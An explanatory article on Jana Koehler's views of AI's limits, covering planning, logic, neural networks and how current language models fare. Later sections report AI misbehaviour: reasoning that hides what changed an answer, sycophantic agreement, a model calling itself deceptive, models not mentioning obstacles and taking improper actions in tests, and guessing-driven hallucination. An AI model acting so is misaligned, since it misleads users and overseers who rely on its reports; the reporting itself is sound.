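# Jana Koehler on what artificial intelligence can and cannot do

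## Who is Jana Koehler, and what has she said about AI?

Jana Koehler is a German computer scientist who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program computes a sequence of actions to get from a given state to a goal. She is a professor at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts in Switzerland, and for nine months in 2019 she headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a research company that public bodies and firms own jointly. Since 2018 she has also written and spoken for people outside her field about what AI can do, where it fails and what companies should expect of it. Nearly all of those texts predate ChatGPT.

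### Career

Koehler was a research assistant at DFKI in Saarbrücken from 1990 to 1996, according to DFKI's (2019) press release announcing her appointment as its head. The online bibliography *Jana Koehler* lists at least 71 papers by her between 1991 and 2025. It dates her doctoral thesis to 1994 and gives its subject as the reuse of old plans in deductive planning systems, which are programs that find a plan by logical proof. A 1995 paper compares reuse with planning from scratch, both in theory and by experiment.

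Koehler did research stays at the universities of Linköping, Maryland, Berkeley and Freiburg. In 1998 she and three colleagues entered a planning program called IPP in a competition in Pittsburgh. Long, Kautz and colleagues (2000), in *The AIPS-98 Planning Competition*, describe the competition as a test of robustness, in which every team's software had to read problems in a common language, PDDL, and give its answers in a prescribed format.

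She then worked in industry, at the lift manufacturer Schindler and at IBM's research laboratory in Rüschlikon, near Zurich. DFKI gives no dates for either post, but her publications suggest that she was at Schindler first. Her papers on lift control date from 1999 to 2002, and most of her work from 2002 onwards is about business processes, the steps by which a company handles an order or a complaint. She co-authored BPMN 2.0, a notation for drawing such processes that became a standard in 2011. After IBM and Schindler, she was professor of computer science in Lucerne. She writes in her PeerJ profile that SGAICO, the Swiss interest group for AI and cognitive science, elected her president in November 2014.

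On 1 February 2019 Koehler succeeded Wolfgang Wahlster, who had run DFKI for 22 years, and also took over his chair of artificial intelligence at Saarland University. DFKI had begun its international search in 2017. On 7 November 2019 she and the supervisory board agreed to end her appointment, and the board named Antonio Krüger, a specialist in human-machine interaction, as the new head. In a press release the next day, DFKI (2019) quoted her as saying that the job had left "clearly too little time for my scientific focus". This explanation comes from her employer's announcement, so it is best read as the version both sides agreed to make public.

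She stayed at DFKI to lead a new research area, "Algorithmic Business and Production". *Easy, adaptable and high-quality Modelling with domain-specific Constraint Patterns* (Saller and Koehler, 2022) still gives her affiliations as DFKI and Saarland University. By early 2024 she was back in Switzerland. *A Systematic Review of Approximability Results for Traveling Salesman Problems* (Saller, Koehler and Karrenbauer, 2023), a survey still being revised that January, lists her under Lucerne. The author's note in KMU-Magazin (2026), a Swiss magazine for small and medium-sized firms, describes her as professor of computer science in Lucerne. She now researches AI methods for digital twins (computer models that mirror a real machine or process) and for processes that change while they run.

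### What automated planning is

*Elevator*, an entry in the planning-problem library PLANLib, describes the general problem of planning a lift's trips. Each passenger has a current floor and a destination, and the planner must find a plan that takes everyone to their destination while doing as well as possible on some criterion.

Suppose a building has floors 0 to 5 and one empty lift at floor 0. Anna is at floor 0 and wants to go to 4. Ben is at 3 and wants to go to 2. Clara is at 1 and wants to go to 5. The planner needs a description of the state, which here is the lift's position and whether each passenger is waiting, on board or at the destination. It also needs a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects. For example, Ben can board only if he is waiting and the lift is at floor 3, and the effect is that he is on board. The goal is for all three to arrive, and the criterion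 is that the lift travels as few floors as possible.

| Plan | Stops | Floors travelled |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger after another | 0, 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 11 |
| Up to the top, then down for Ben | 0, 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 | 8 |
| Ben's trip during the ascent | 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 7 |

All three plans are correct because each ends with everyone on the right floor, but only the last is optimal. The lift must climb five floors to take Clara to the top, and it must also carry Ben down one floor. If it takes Ben before reaching the top, it has to climb that one floor again, so it travels 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 floors. If it takes Ben afterwards, it has to come down from floor 5 to floor 2, so it travels 5 + 3 = 8 floors.

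In the best plan, Anna and Clara ride down a floor when they want to go up. If the building's owner forbids this, the seven-floor plan is no longer correct, and the best answer is eight. So the solution depends on a complete and exact statement of the problem, including rules that a person might not think to mention.

With three passengers, the problem can be solved by hand. The lift has six possible positions and each passenger has three possible conditions, so there are 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 states. Every further passenger triples that number, and with twenty passengers it is about 21 billion. Much of planning research is about finding good plans without going through every state. Competition problems are harder in other ways too. ICAPS's *Elevators*, from a later planning contest, combines fast lifts that stop only at certain floors with slow ones that serve every floor in one part of the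 building, and limits how many people each lift can hold.

Koehler's lift papers dealt with a version of this found in large office buildings. In a lift with destination control, people enter the floor they want before they board, so the controller has the information assumed in the example above.

This background helps to explain what she looks for in an AI system. Every action in a plan has explicit conditions and effects, so a second program can check step by step that the finished plan works. A plan that leaves Clara on floor 4 is wrong, however sensible the rest of it looks. When a plan runs thousands of times, in a lift or on a production line, even a small detour adds up. Correctness is a recurring theme in the titles of her papers, from the "correct modification" of plans in 1994, through formal verification of business software in 2002, to checking industrial process models for soundness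 in 2009. In 2022 Saller and Koehler proposed a library of ready-made patterns for scheduling problems that included expert knowledge about each problem, so that the resulting model would be "not only correct but also of high quality".

Sometimes finding the best solution is impractical. The travelling salesman problem asks for a shortest route through a list of cities. In its general form it is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time when the list is long. Researchers therefore look for fast algorithms with a guarantee, for instance that the route will never be more than one and a half times as long as the shortest one. Saller and colleagues collected the best known guarantees for fourteen well-known variants of the problem, along with results on how good a guarantee can possibly get. They found that researchers often use one name for different variants,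 or different names for the same one, which makes it hard to tell which guarantee applies to which problem. They propose a scheme that defines each variant by its traveller, targets, tour, costs and objectives. These details matter because one extra condition can change the best answer, as the rule about riding the wrong way in the lift did.

### The kinds of AI she writes about

The lift planner is an example of logic-based AI. These systems store knowledge as explicit statements, such as "Ben is at floor 3", and use formal rules to draw conclusions from them. People write the statements and rules, so they can read and correct them.

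In machine learning, a method fits a program's behaviour to data or feedback, so people do not have to write the rules. A lift company could, for example, give a learning program records of past journeys to forecast which floors will be busy at half past eight in the morning. The forecast might be very useful, but it would not be certain. Many such programs are neural networks, which are learned functions made of connected units. Each connection has a numerical weight, and training adjusts these weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

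A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one.

Two more terms, weak and strong AI, describe how much a system can do, whatever its method. In *Zum Begriff der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("On the Concept of Artificial Intelligence"), Koehler (2021) uses "weak AI" for a system that may be better than people at one special task, such as chess, but fails completely at quite different ones. Strong AI, which she also calls artificial general intelligence, would equal or surpass people in every respect. Philosophers sometimes reserve "strong AI" for a machine that really has a mind. Koehler defines the term by performance, although she adds that trying to build such a system immediately raises the question of consciousness.

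### Her public texts on AI

Most of Koehler's papers address other specialists. These are the main texts in which she discusses AI more broadly:

- **2018, journal article.** "Business Process Innovation with Artificial Intelligence", in *European Business & Management*, deals with the benefits and operational risks of AI in companies.
- **25 February 2019, address.** Koehler spoke in Saarbrücken at the ceremony for her new post. DFKI (2019) printed her remarks on the opportunities of AI and on her plans as head in its March newsletter.
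- **2019, newsletter piece.** "Better L-AI-fe", two pages in the following issue, is about AI for the good life. She wrote it with Reinhard Karger, DFKI's spokesman.
- **2020, handbook chapter.** "Zum Begriff der Künstlichen Intelligenz", written for a handbook on AI and the arts, is her fullest account of the methods of AI and their limits. It ends with four basic problems that she considered unsolved.
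- **2021, conference paper.** "Management of Artificial Intelligence" asks about the feasibility, desirability and viability of AI projects.
- **January/February 2026, magazine article.** "Entscheidungsfindung mit KI" ("Decision-making with AI"), in KMU-Magazin, describes uses of AI in Swiss organisations. Her co-author is Leif Brandes, professor of marketing at the University of Lucerne, with whom she runs a course on managing AI. SATW's *Where AI provides concrete benefits today* presents the article as part of a series that grew out of a guide to AI for smaller firms by SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences.

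De Gruyter was due to publish the handbook chapter in 2021, according to the preprint, but the book may have appeared later. In the preprint, Koehler lists dates between 25 June and 20 July 2020 for when she last opened her web sources, so her statements in the chapter are evidence of what she thought in the summer of 2020.

ChatGPT was released more than two years later, on 30 November 2022, according to *Mehr Veränderung wagen* (2024), an interview in DNH about AI at German universities. Of the six texts, only the article with Brandes is more recent than that release. It mentions chatbots and generative AI among many other applications, but it is about what companies are trying out and does not return to the four problems of 2020. The chapter illustrates the state of language technology with voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Koehler judged that they could not yet hold a complex conversation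 in which the context changes.

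## How does she explain the strengths and failures of logic and machine learning?

In her 2020 handbook chapter, Koehler attributes the failures of logic-based AI to the fact that rules about the real world almost always have exceptions. Machine learning doesn't need hand-written rules, but what a system learns depends on its data, and nobody can be sure that the data cover what will happen later. She recommends addressing both problems by building each system for one task in a limited environment.

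### Rules and their exceptions

Logic had its greatest influence on AI in the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers tried to express human knowledge in formulas and human thinking in logical rules. Koehler uses three examples to show where this led to trouble. The first is a well-known puzzle called the Nixon diamond:

1. Nixon is a Quaker.
2. Nixon is a Republican.
3. Quakers are pacifists.
4. Republicans are not pacifists.

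Statements 1 and 3 imply that Nixon is a pacifist, while statements 2 and 4 imply that he is not. Both inferences are valid, so at least one of the four statements must be false. Until someone finds it, the collection is useless, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, and a program that stored these four could prove any statement, true or false.

The contradiction probably comes from statements 3 and 4, which are true of many people but not of everyone. If the programmer weakens them to "Quakers are usually pacifists" and "Republicans are usually not pacifists", the contradiction disappears, but it is still unclear whether Nixon is a pacifist. The program can either draw no conclusion or apply one rule and ignore the other. To do better, it would need information about Nixon himself.

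Koehler's second example begins with "Max is a human being" and "No human being can fly", from which it follows that Max cannot fly. Then we learn that Max is a pilot. She explains that "fly" now means flying an aircraft. A programmer could give the two meanings different names, and it would still be true that Max cannot fly in the first sense. But the programmer has to notice the ambiguity beforehand, and everyday language is full of ambiguous words.

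If the program has only one word for flying, adding a rule that pilots can fly makes it keep its old conclusion and also draw the opposite one, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that non-monotonic logics allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information arrives. The bibliography *Jana Koehler* lists a 1997 paper of hers on using such logics to encode planning problems. In the chapter, she names them among the systems that often became too complex to compute with.

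The third example is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It is the difficulty of stating or computing everything that an action leaves unchanged. Koehler imagines a robot that takes a box from a shelf and carries it away. The contents stay in the box and the shelf stays where it was. But the robot might tilt the box and spill something, or turn abruptly and knock over the shelf. She concludes that every rule has any number of exceptions, and that nobody can fully describe an action's direct and indirect effects.

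The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows how quickly the number of sentences grows when a program must be told what each action does not change. If a program is told only that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position, it cannot infer that a red object is still red after a move. Somebody has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra sentences. A robot with 50 actions in a world with 200 properties would need nearly 10,000 sentences to state what its actions do not change.

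Koehler wrote in 2020 that nobody had solved the frame problem satisfactorily, but the encyclopedia entry she recommends in a footnote calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Researchers found ways to express in logic the default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. With this rule, the programmer does not have to write the sentence about the shelf. However, the robot cannot infer from this rule that a tilted box may spill.

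The entry treats that as a wider problem, which philosophers took up, of how a system can work out which consequences matter without going through everything it knows. Its example is a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. Many programs update only what the action obviously concerns, here the cup's position and the cupboard's contents. If a spoon was in the cup, the program's records may still place the spoon in the cupboard. Koehler's questions about the box belong to this wider problem, so her verdict holds up better there than for the technical problem.

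The lift planner described earlier avoids the difficulty. When Ben boards, the program changes Ben's condition and leaves everything else as it was. This is safe because nothing else can happen in its model, where doors never jam and nobody gets off at the wrong floor.

### How a neural network learns

Koehler attributes the rise of machine learning to the data that digitalisation produces and to computing power that is always available over the internet. She distinguishes three kinds of learning. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for patterns in data without any answers provided. It can group customers with similar buying habits, for example, or find irregular records. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the desired answer, such as a picture labelled with the name of the object it shows. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives positive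 or negative feedback. A self-driving car can learn to park this way, preferably in a simulation, where failed attempts do no damage.

She describes neural networks as one of the most important methods of supervised learning. Her example network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the question "Does the picture show a deciduous tree?", where 0.9 means "fairly certainly yes" and 0.1 means "probably not".

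The following network is invented and much too small for real use, but it follows the steps she describes. It receives two measurements from a picture, 0.8 for greenness and 0.5 for roundness. Two hidden nodes, A and B, connect the inputs to the output. The weights start at arbitrary values.

1. **Weighted sums.** Node A has the weights 0.5 and 0.4, so its sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Node B has the weights 0.5 and −1, so its sum is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1.
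2. **Threshold.** A hidden node passes on its sum only if it is above zero. A passes on 0.6 and B passes on 0.
3. **Output.** The connections from A and B to the output have the weights 0.5 and 0.7. The output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3.
4. **Error.** The picture shows an oak, so the answer should have been 1. The error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
5. **Shares of the error.** A's share is the error times the weight of its connection to the output, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. B passed on nothing, so its weights stay as they are.
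6. **New weights.** Each remaining weight changes by the error at the node it leads to, multiplied by the value that came along the connection.

| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenness to A | 0.5 | 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Roundness to A | 0.4 | 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 0.575 |
| A to output | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.92 |

If the same picture goes through the network again, A's sum is about 0.91 and the output is about 0.84, so the error has fallen from 0.7 to 0.16. Real training usually changes the weights in much smaller steps, because a correction that reduces the error for one picture can increase it for another. After many pictures, the weights settle at values that give a small error overall. In the networks Koehler describes, people choose the number of layers and nodes beforehand, and training changes only the weights.

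No one had to write a rule about trees, with or without exceptions, but that also means there is no rule to inspect. A reader of the Nixon example can identify "Quakers are pacifists" as the faulty sentence, but none of this network's six weights is a statement that could be true or false.

### Why learning comes without a guarantee

According to Koehler, no approach to machine learning can guarantee how well the learned system will work in use. Her first reason is that the training data should contain the different kinds of cases in the same proportions as the real application, but often nobody knows those proportions. If most of the training pictures show trees in summer, the network has few examples to help it recognize a bare oak in January. Koehler writes that wrong outputs are very common in parts of the application that were underrepresented in or missing from the training data.

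She calls this problem concept drift. Others usually use the term only for changes that come after training, and her advice fits that meaning well. Since a system's surroundings will always change, she recommends training it repeatedly and, where possible, monitoring it for drift. For example, the forecast of which floors in an office building will be busy at half past eight becomes wrong if the largest tenant lets its staff start at ten, even though nobody has changed the program.

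Her last reason is deliberate manipulation, which can be very easy and may go unnoticed. Suppose a node adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, which may be enough to reverse the answer, while the picture looks the same. Koehler cites a 2017 conference paper on "universal" disturbances, faint patterns that each cause errors in many different pictures.

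Statistics can offer a limited guarantee about a system's error rate. If a tree recogniser gets 2% of 10,000 randomly chosen test pictures wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 1.7% and 2.3%. But this holds only for pictures drawn at random from the same source as the test pictures. Koehler objects that a system in use will also have to process other pictures, including some that an attacker has prepared.

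A more important exception is that individual results can be checked. A learned system can propose a mathematical proof, and a separate program can check every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is certain, even if the system's next ten attempts are wrong. Likewise, a neural network could plan the lift's stops, and a simple program could confirm that Anna, Ben and Clara all arrive. Koehler's claim still applies to the network, because nobody can guarantee that it will find a correct plan, but it doesn't apply to a plan that has passed the check.

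What the check can prove depends on the question. Following the seven-floor plan step by step shows only that it works. Proving that there is no six-floor plan takes a separate argument, like the one about Clara's five floors and Ben's detour. Many tasks have no formal check at all. For example, a program cannot prove from the pixels whether a picture shows an oak.

### One task in a bounded environment

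Koehler thinks developers can manage these difficulties, including the frame problem, if they tailor a system to one concrete task in a clearly bounded environment. Her examples from logic include satisfiability checkers, programs that look for a way to make a set of simple logical statements all true at once. They can handle formulas with millions of variables, and engineers use them to check safety-critical properties of technical systems and to configure complex products.

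For a lift, the rules might be "If the motor is running, the door is locked" and "If the door is locked, it is not open". To test the design, an engineer adds the dangerous case, "The motor is running and the door is open", and checks whether all three statements can be true together. They cannot, because the two rules imply that the door is not open when the motor is running. The checker therefore reports that the statements are unsatisfiable, which proves that under these rules the lift never moves with its door open.

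Koehler also uses board games such as chess and Go as examples. The programs that play them combine many methods, including neural networks. Games suit the remedy well because their rules are complete and do not change, and a move affects only the squares that the rules specify. These programs are weak AI in her sense. She notes that people and machines play these games in fundamentally different ways and can learn from each other.

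She praises what focused systems had achieved by 2020. Speech recognition was a proven technology, and image processing and translation gave usable results. In some applications, she writes, language and image systems produced results that were indistinguishable from human work or even better. A car's navigation system combines both traditions, using deep learning to recognise the spoken destination and a search algorithm to compute the route.

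This praise is compatible with her doubts about guarantees, since a system can be better than people on average and still fail badly in a particular case. Human experts can't guarantee their answers either, so the lack of a guarantee matters most where a rare error would be very harmful or where a method with checkable answers is available.

The remedy also has limits. A narrow task makes it easier to collect representative data, but someone can still manipulate a system that only recognises trees. Even in a bounded environment such as an office building, tenants change their working hours.

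### An example from the factory

Koehler applied this approach herself in a study with nine colleagues, published in the journal *Constraints* in 2021. A cable tree is a branching bundle of cables that carries power and signals through a product (Koehler, Bürgler and colleagues, 2020, *Cable Tree Wiring*). A VW Golf 7 contains 14 of them, with 1,633 cables in total. Workers in low-wage countries still assemble most cable trees by hand, but the Swiss company Komax builds a machine whose robot arm plugs the cable ends into their sockets.

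The study is about the order in which the arm should insert the cables. A cable already in place can block the way to another socket. The machine can put the loose end of a cable into storage and continue with a different one, but some cables are too short for this, and the arm may get caught in the stored ones.

One small example has three cables. Cables A and B each have two ends to plug in (A1 and A2, B1 and B2), and cable C has one. The five ends can be inserted in 5! = 120 different orders. The main rules are that A2 and C must come before B2, that B2 must come before A1, and that B1 must follow B2 immediately unless it is already in place. The first two rules leave only "A2, C, B2, A1" and "C, A2, B2, A1" for the ends other than B1. In each, B1 can go in any of the three places before B2 or directly after it, which makes eight valid orders. A further rule, that B1 must come before C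 or before A1, excludes none of them.

To choose among valid orders, the researchers gave each one a cost. For k insertions, it is

k³S + k²M + kL + N.

S is the number of cables the machine interrupts, M is the largest number in storage at once, L is the longest wait of a stored end, and N is the number of broken "soft" rules, which are preferences rather than requirements. The powers of k give S the most weight, followed by M, L and N. The order C, A2, B2, B1, A1 breaks one soft rule and interrupts only cable A, whose second end waits while two other ends are inserted. Its total is 125 + 25 + 10 + 1 = 161, and no valid order has a lower total.

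Real cable trees are much larger, and those in the study have 43 insertions on average, which can be ordered in about 6 × 10⁵² ways. The researchers proved that the general problem is NP-hard, like the travelling salesman problem. They collected 205 problems from industry and 73 artificial ones, with up to 198 insertions. In 22 of these 278 problems, the rules contradict each other, so no valid order exists.

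Seven solvers each had five minutes per problem. Constraint solvers narrow down the possible positions of each insertion. Mixed-integer solvers work with inequalities over whole numbers, and the other two extend satisfiability checking to arithmetic and costs. The table shows each solver's results on the 256 solvable problems, using default settings and the formulation with which it found optimal orders for the most problems.

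| Solver | Method | Optimal order | Any valid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google OR-Tools | Constraints | 228 | 233 |
| Chuffed | Constraints | 144 | 229 |
| IBM Cplex CP | Constraints | 139 | 256 |
| Gurobi | Mixed-integer | 134 | 153 |
| IBM Cplex MIP | Mixed-integer | 126 | 203 |
| Microsoft Z3 | Extended satisfiability | 96 | 96 |
| OptiMathSAT | Extended satisfiability | 26 | 26 |

Cplex CP found a valid order for every solvable problem. It also found the optimal order for another 54 problems but could not prove that it was optimal. OR-Tools was much better at such proofs. With eight parallel workers and different search settings, it found optimal orders for 236 problems and valid ones for 17 more. All three constraint solvers immediately detected the 22 contradictory problems.

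Koehler and colleagues wrote a separate program to check the solvers' results. It tested every order against all the rules and recalculated its objective value. This showed that Cplex CP had labelled a few orders optimal although other solvers had found slightly better ones. Cplex CP stops when its result is within a set tolerance of the best possible value, and because the objective values are large, even a tiny relative tolerance can allow several broken soft rules.

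For the largest problems, a valid order was not necessarily a good one. On one problem with 198 insertions, the value Cplex CP was trying to minimize fell from about 630 million after two minutes to 288 million after twenty, and the solver still could not prove that 288 million was the minimum.

Technicians spend up to several days working out a layout and an insertion order on the machine. Given the same layout, the solvers matched the technicians on small cable trees and did much better on large ones. Compared with less experienced technicians, the solvers sometimes cut the cost by up to 30%. The technicians' orders often broke the study's rules but still worked. The rules are deliberately cautious so that the software never suggests an order that fails on the machine, but they also exclude many orders that would have worked.

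## Do the limits she named still hold for today's language models?

Koehler closed her 2020 chapter with four basic problems that AI research had failed to solve for decades: abstraction, analogy, argumentation and everyday knowledge. She calls them the "four big As" because all four begin with A in German (everyday knowledge is *Alltagswissen*). She does not appear to have commented publicly on ChatGPT or any later language model, so the results below apply to what she wrote in 2020, and her opinion may now be quite different.

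Language models have made progress on all four problems. Her remarks about conversation and analogy are now the most outdated, but her concern about whether a system can give the real reasons for its decisions is still relevant.

### Conversations in a changing context

Koehler remarked that voice assistants could not yet follow a complex conversation when the context changes, but today's language models can. For example, a user can ask ChatGPT to plan lift trips for Anna, Ben and Clara, mention that Ben uses a wheelchair, ask about fire regulations and then write, "Does the wheelchair change the first plan?" The model can return to the plan and revise it.

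Long chains of changes are harder for language models to track. Michael Hahn, a computational linguist at Saarland University, gave models a story in which several people pass two books around a group, and asked who had which book at the end. The more often the books changed hands, the less accurate the answers became, according to the university's *Why does AI struggle with logical thinking?* (2025). A medical system with this weakness might confuse the order of a patient's symptoms, test results and drugs.

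Hahn blames the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It has a fixed number of layers, each of which does one round of calculation. To find a book after sixteen passes, a network could combine the passes in pairs, leaving eight double passes, then four, two and one, which takes four rounds. A thousand passes take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so with this method a long enough story needs more layers than the network has. Hahn's team has proved that such networks make systematic errors that neither more training data nor better prompts can remove.

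Models can get around the fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate steps, such as "after the third pass, Ben has the red book". Each written step becomes input for another run through all the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that an idealised transformer can solve any problem of this kind, where a system moves among a finite number of states, using a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. A real model still has to learn to write the right steps, but the fixed number of layers no longer rules out a correct answer.

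### Abstraction

Koehler writes that people can easily describe the same thing at different levels of abstraction, but that researchers understand very little about how an AI system could do so. Her example is the neural network, whose weights mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers would have to understand abstraction well enough to compute it in order to translate the weights into ordinary concepts.

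Part of this translation now works. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, broke down the internal values of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that become active when a particular concept is involved. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and helped to activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the answer changed to match the new state, the label "Texas" was more than a plausible interpretation. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

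The puzzle collection ARC-AGI-2 tests whether models can form abstractions of their own. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. At a press briefing in August 2025, a week after the release of GPT-5, the Tübingen linguist and computer scientist Michael Franke pointed out that GPT-5 did much worse on these puzzles than the rival model Grok, and said he saw no progress towards general AI (Science Media Center Germany, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?*, 2025). GPT-5 had solved about 10% of the puzzles and Grok 4 about 16%. In February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Developers can train a model on similar puzzles, so such a score is weaker evidence that the model can find unfamiliar kinds of rules.

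Thilo Hagendorff, who studies the ethics and safety of language models in Stuttgart, described a more surprising case at the same briefing. His group trained a model on wrong answers, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When the model was then asked about itself, it described its behaviour as deceptive, although no training example had contained such a description. It had moved from single answers to a general statement about them, which is the kind of switch Koehler had in mind. Hagendorff speaks of situational awareness, but Franke was wary of the term and said he would always qualify it.

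### Analogy

Koehler uses "analogy" to mean the ability to see connections between things that seem unrelated at first, which she considers part of human creativity. She quotes Schopenhauer as saying that the task is to think what nobody has yet thought about something everybody sees.

Mathematics is a good test because experts can tell whether an idea is new. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which every rule connects two unknowns, and the value of the first determines the value of the second. Suppose each employee gets a number from 0 to 9, and one rule requires Ben's number to be Anna's plus 3, starting again at 0 after 9. If all the rules are compatible and link everyone together, the puzzle can be solved easily by trying each of the ten possible numbers for Anna, because her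 number determines everyone else's.

If only 99% of the rules can hold together, this method fails because nobody knows which rules to ignore. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard even to tell such a puzzle from one in which at most 1% of the rules can hold together, provided there are enough possible values. If so, it is also NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems.

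In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Every expert in the field had been looking at the same problem, so the result fits Schopenhauer's description very well. It is less clear that the system used analogy in the narrow sense of carrying over an idea from a seemingly unrelated subject, because a finished proof does not show how its author found the idea. But Koehler cared about analogy because of its role in creativity, and the proof is strong evidence that the system was creative.

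### Argumentation

Koehler's third problem has two parts. A system should be able to justify a decision from solid facts and goals in a way that others can follow, which she regards as a precondition for democratic decisions. It should also be able to engage with other people's arguments and, if necessary, revise its view of the world.

In mathematics, AI systems can now give complete justifications. OpenAI's proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

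A Lean proof shows why a theorem is true. When a model recommends a treatment or rejects a loan application, people also want to know what the decision was based on, and the model's written reasons can mislead them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. For the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its written reasoning. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

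Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in simple addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it was not the one the network had used. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may have changed. The underlying problem remains, because training a model on explanations that people find convincing does not directly teach it to describe its own calculation.

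As for revising a view, language models do change their answers when a user objects, but they may also do so when the user is wrong. Franke mentioned this tendency to flatter and agree among the known problems that OpenAI said it had reduced in GPT-5. A model that gave in to every objection would not be responding to arguments in Koehler's sense.

### Everyday knowledge

For Koehler, everyday knowledge ranges from the effects of basic physical laws to a society's economic and social rules. AI systems would have to acquire it, use it and be able to forget it.

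Psychologists test one part of social knowledge with stories about false beliefs. For example, Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves the key to a shelf. A child who understands that Anna can be wrong will expect her to look in the drawer. Hagendorff said at the briefing that the models he tested about five years earlier had failed these tests completely. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was the first to do fairly well, though small changes to a story could easily make it fail. By August 2025, he said, models had become superhuman at this and could handle nested cases, such as what Clara thinks Ben believes about Anna's intentions.

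Physical common sense developed more slowly, at least in models that process video. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido, Kao and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through something solid. Most models were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, while people were almost always right. These results are from June 2025 and are weak evidence about the video models of late 2026.

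A language model may also know a social rule without following it. A good employee who cannot finish a job because a file is missing will mention the file. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than their predecessor in two tests. The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and additional instructions in OpenAI's coding agent made the omissions much rarer. A model that passes a test about Clara's beliefs about Ben can presumably tell that its user would want to hear about the missing file, but it doesn't always mention it.

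Forgetting is still difficult for language models. In logic-based AI, a programmer can delete a sentence that is no longer true, but a language model stores the same fact across many weights that also store other things. Developers therefore usually give the model newer information as input and hope that it uses this instead of what it learned in training.

### Why language models hallucinate

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. Koehler's chapter predates the public debate about hallucinations, but they are a good example of her point that learning comes without a guarantee.

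In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues identify two causes of hallucination. The first is in the training text. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model can only guess a birthday it has not read. Statisticians can estimate how many facts are missing from a sample by counting those that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

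The second cause explains why later training does not fix the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
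| Always answer | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Answer only when sure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With the usual scoring, the model that makes 30 false statements wins. Developers who choose their models by such scores therefore reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it must be, and setting the penalty accordingly. If the required confidence is t, an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

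p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 75% the penalty is 3 points, as in the table, so a guess with a 25% chance is a bad bet.

OpenAI's own figures from September 2025 show how much abstaining can reduce wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it made far fewer errors but scored slightly lower on accuracy, the usual measure.

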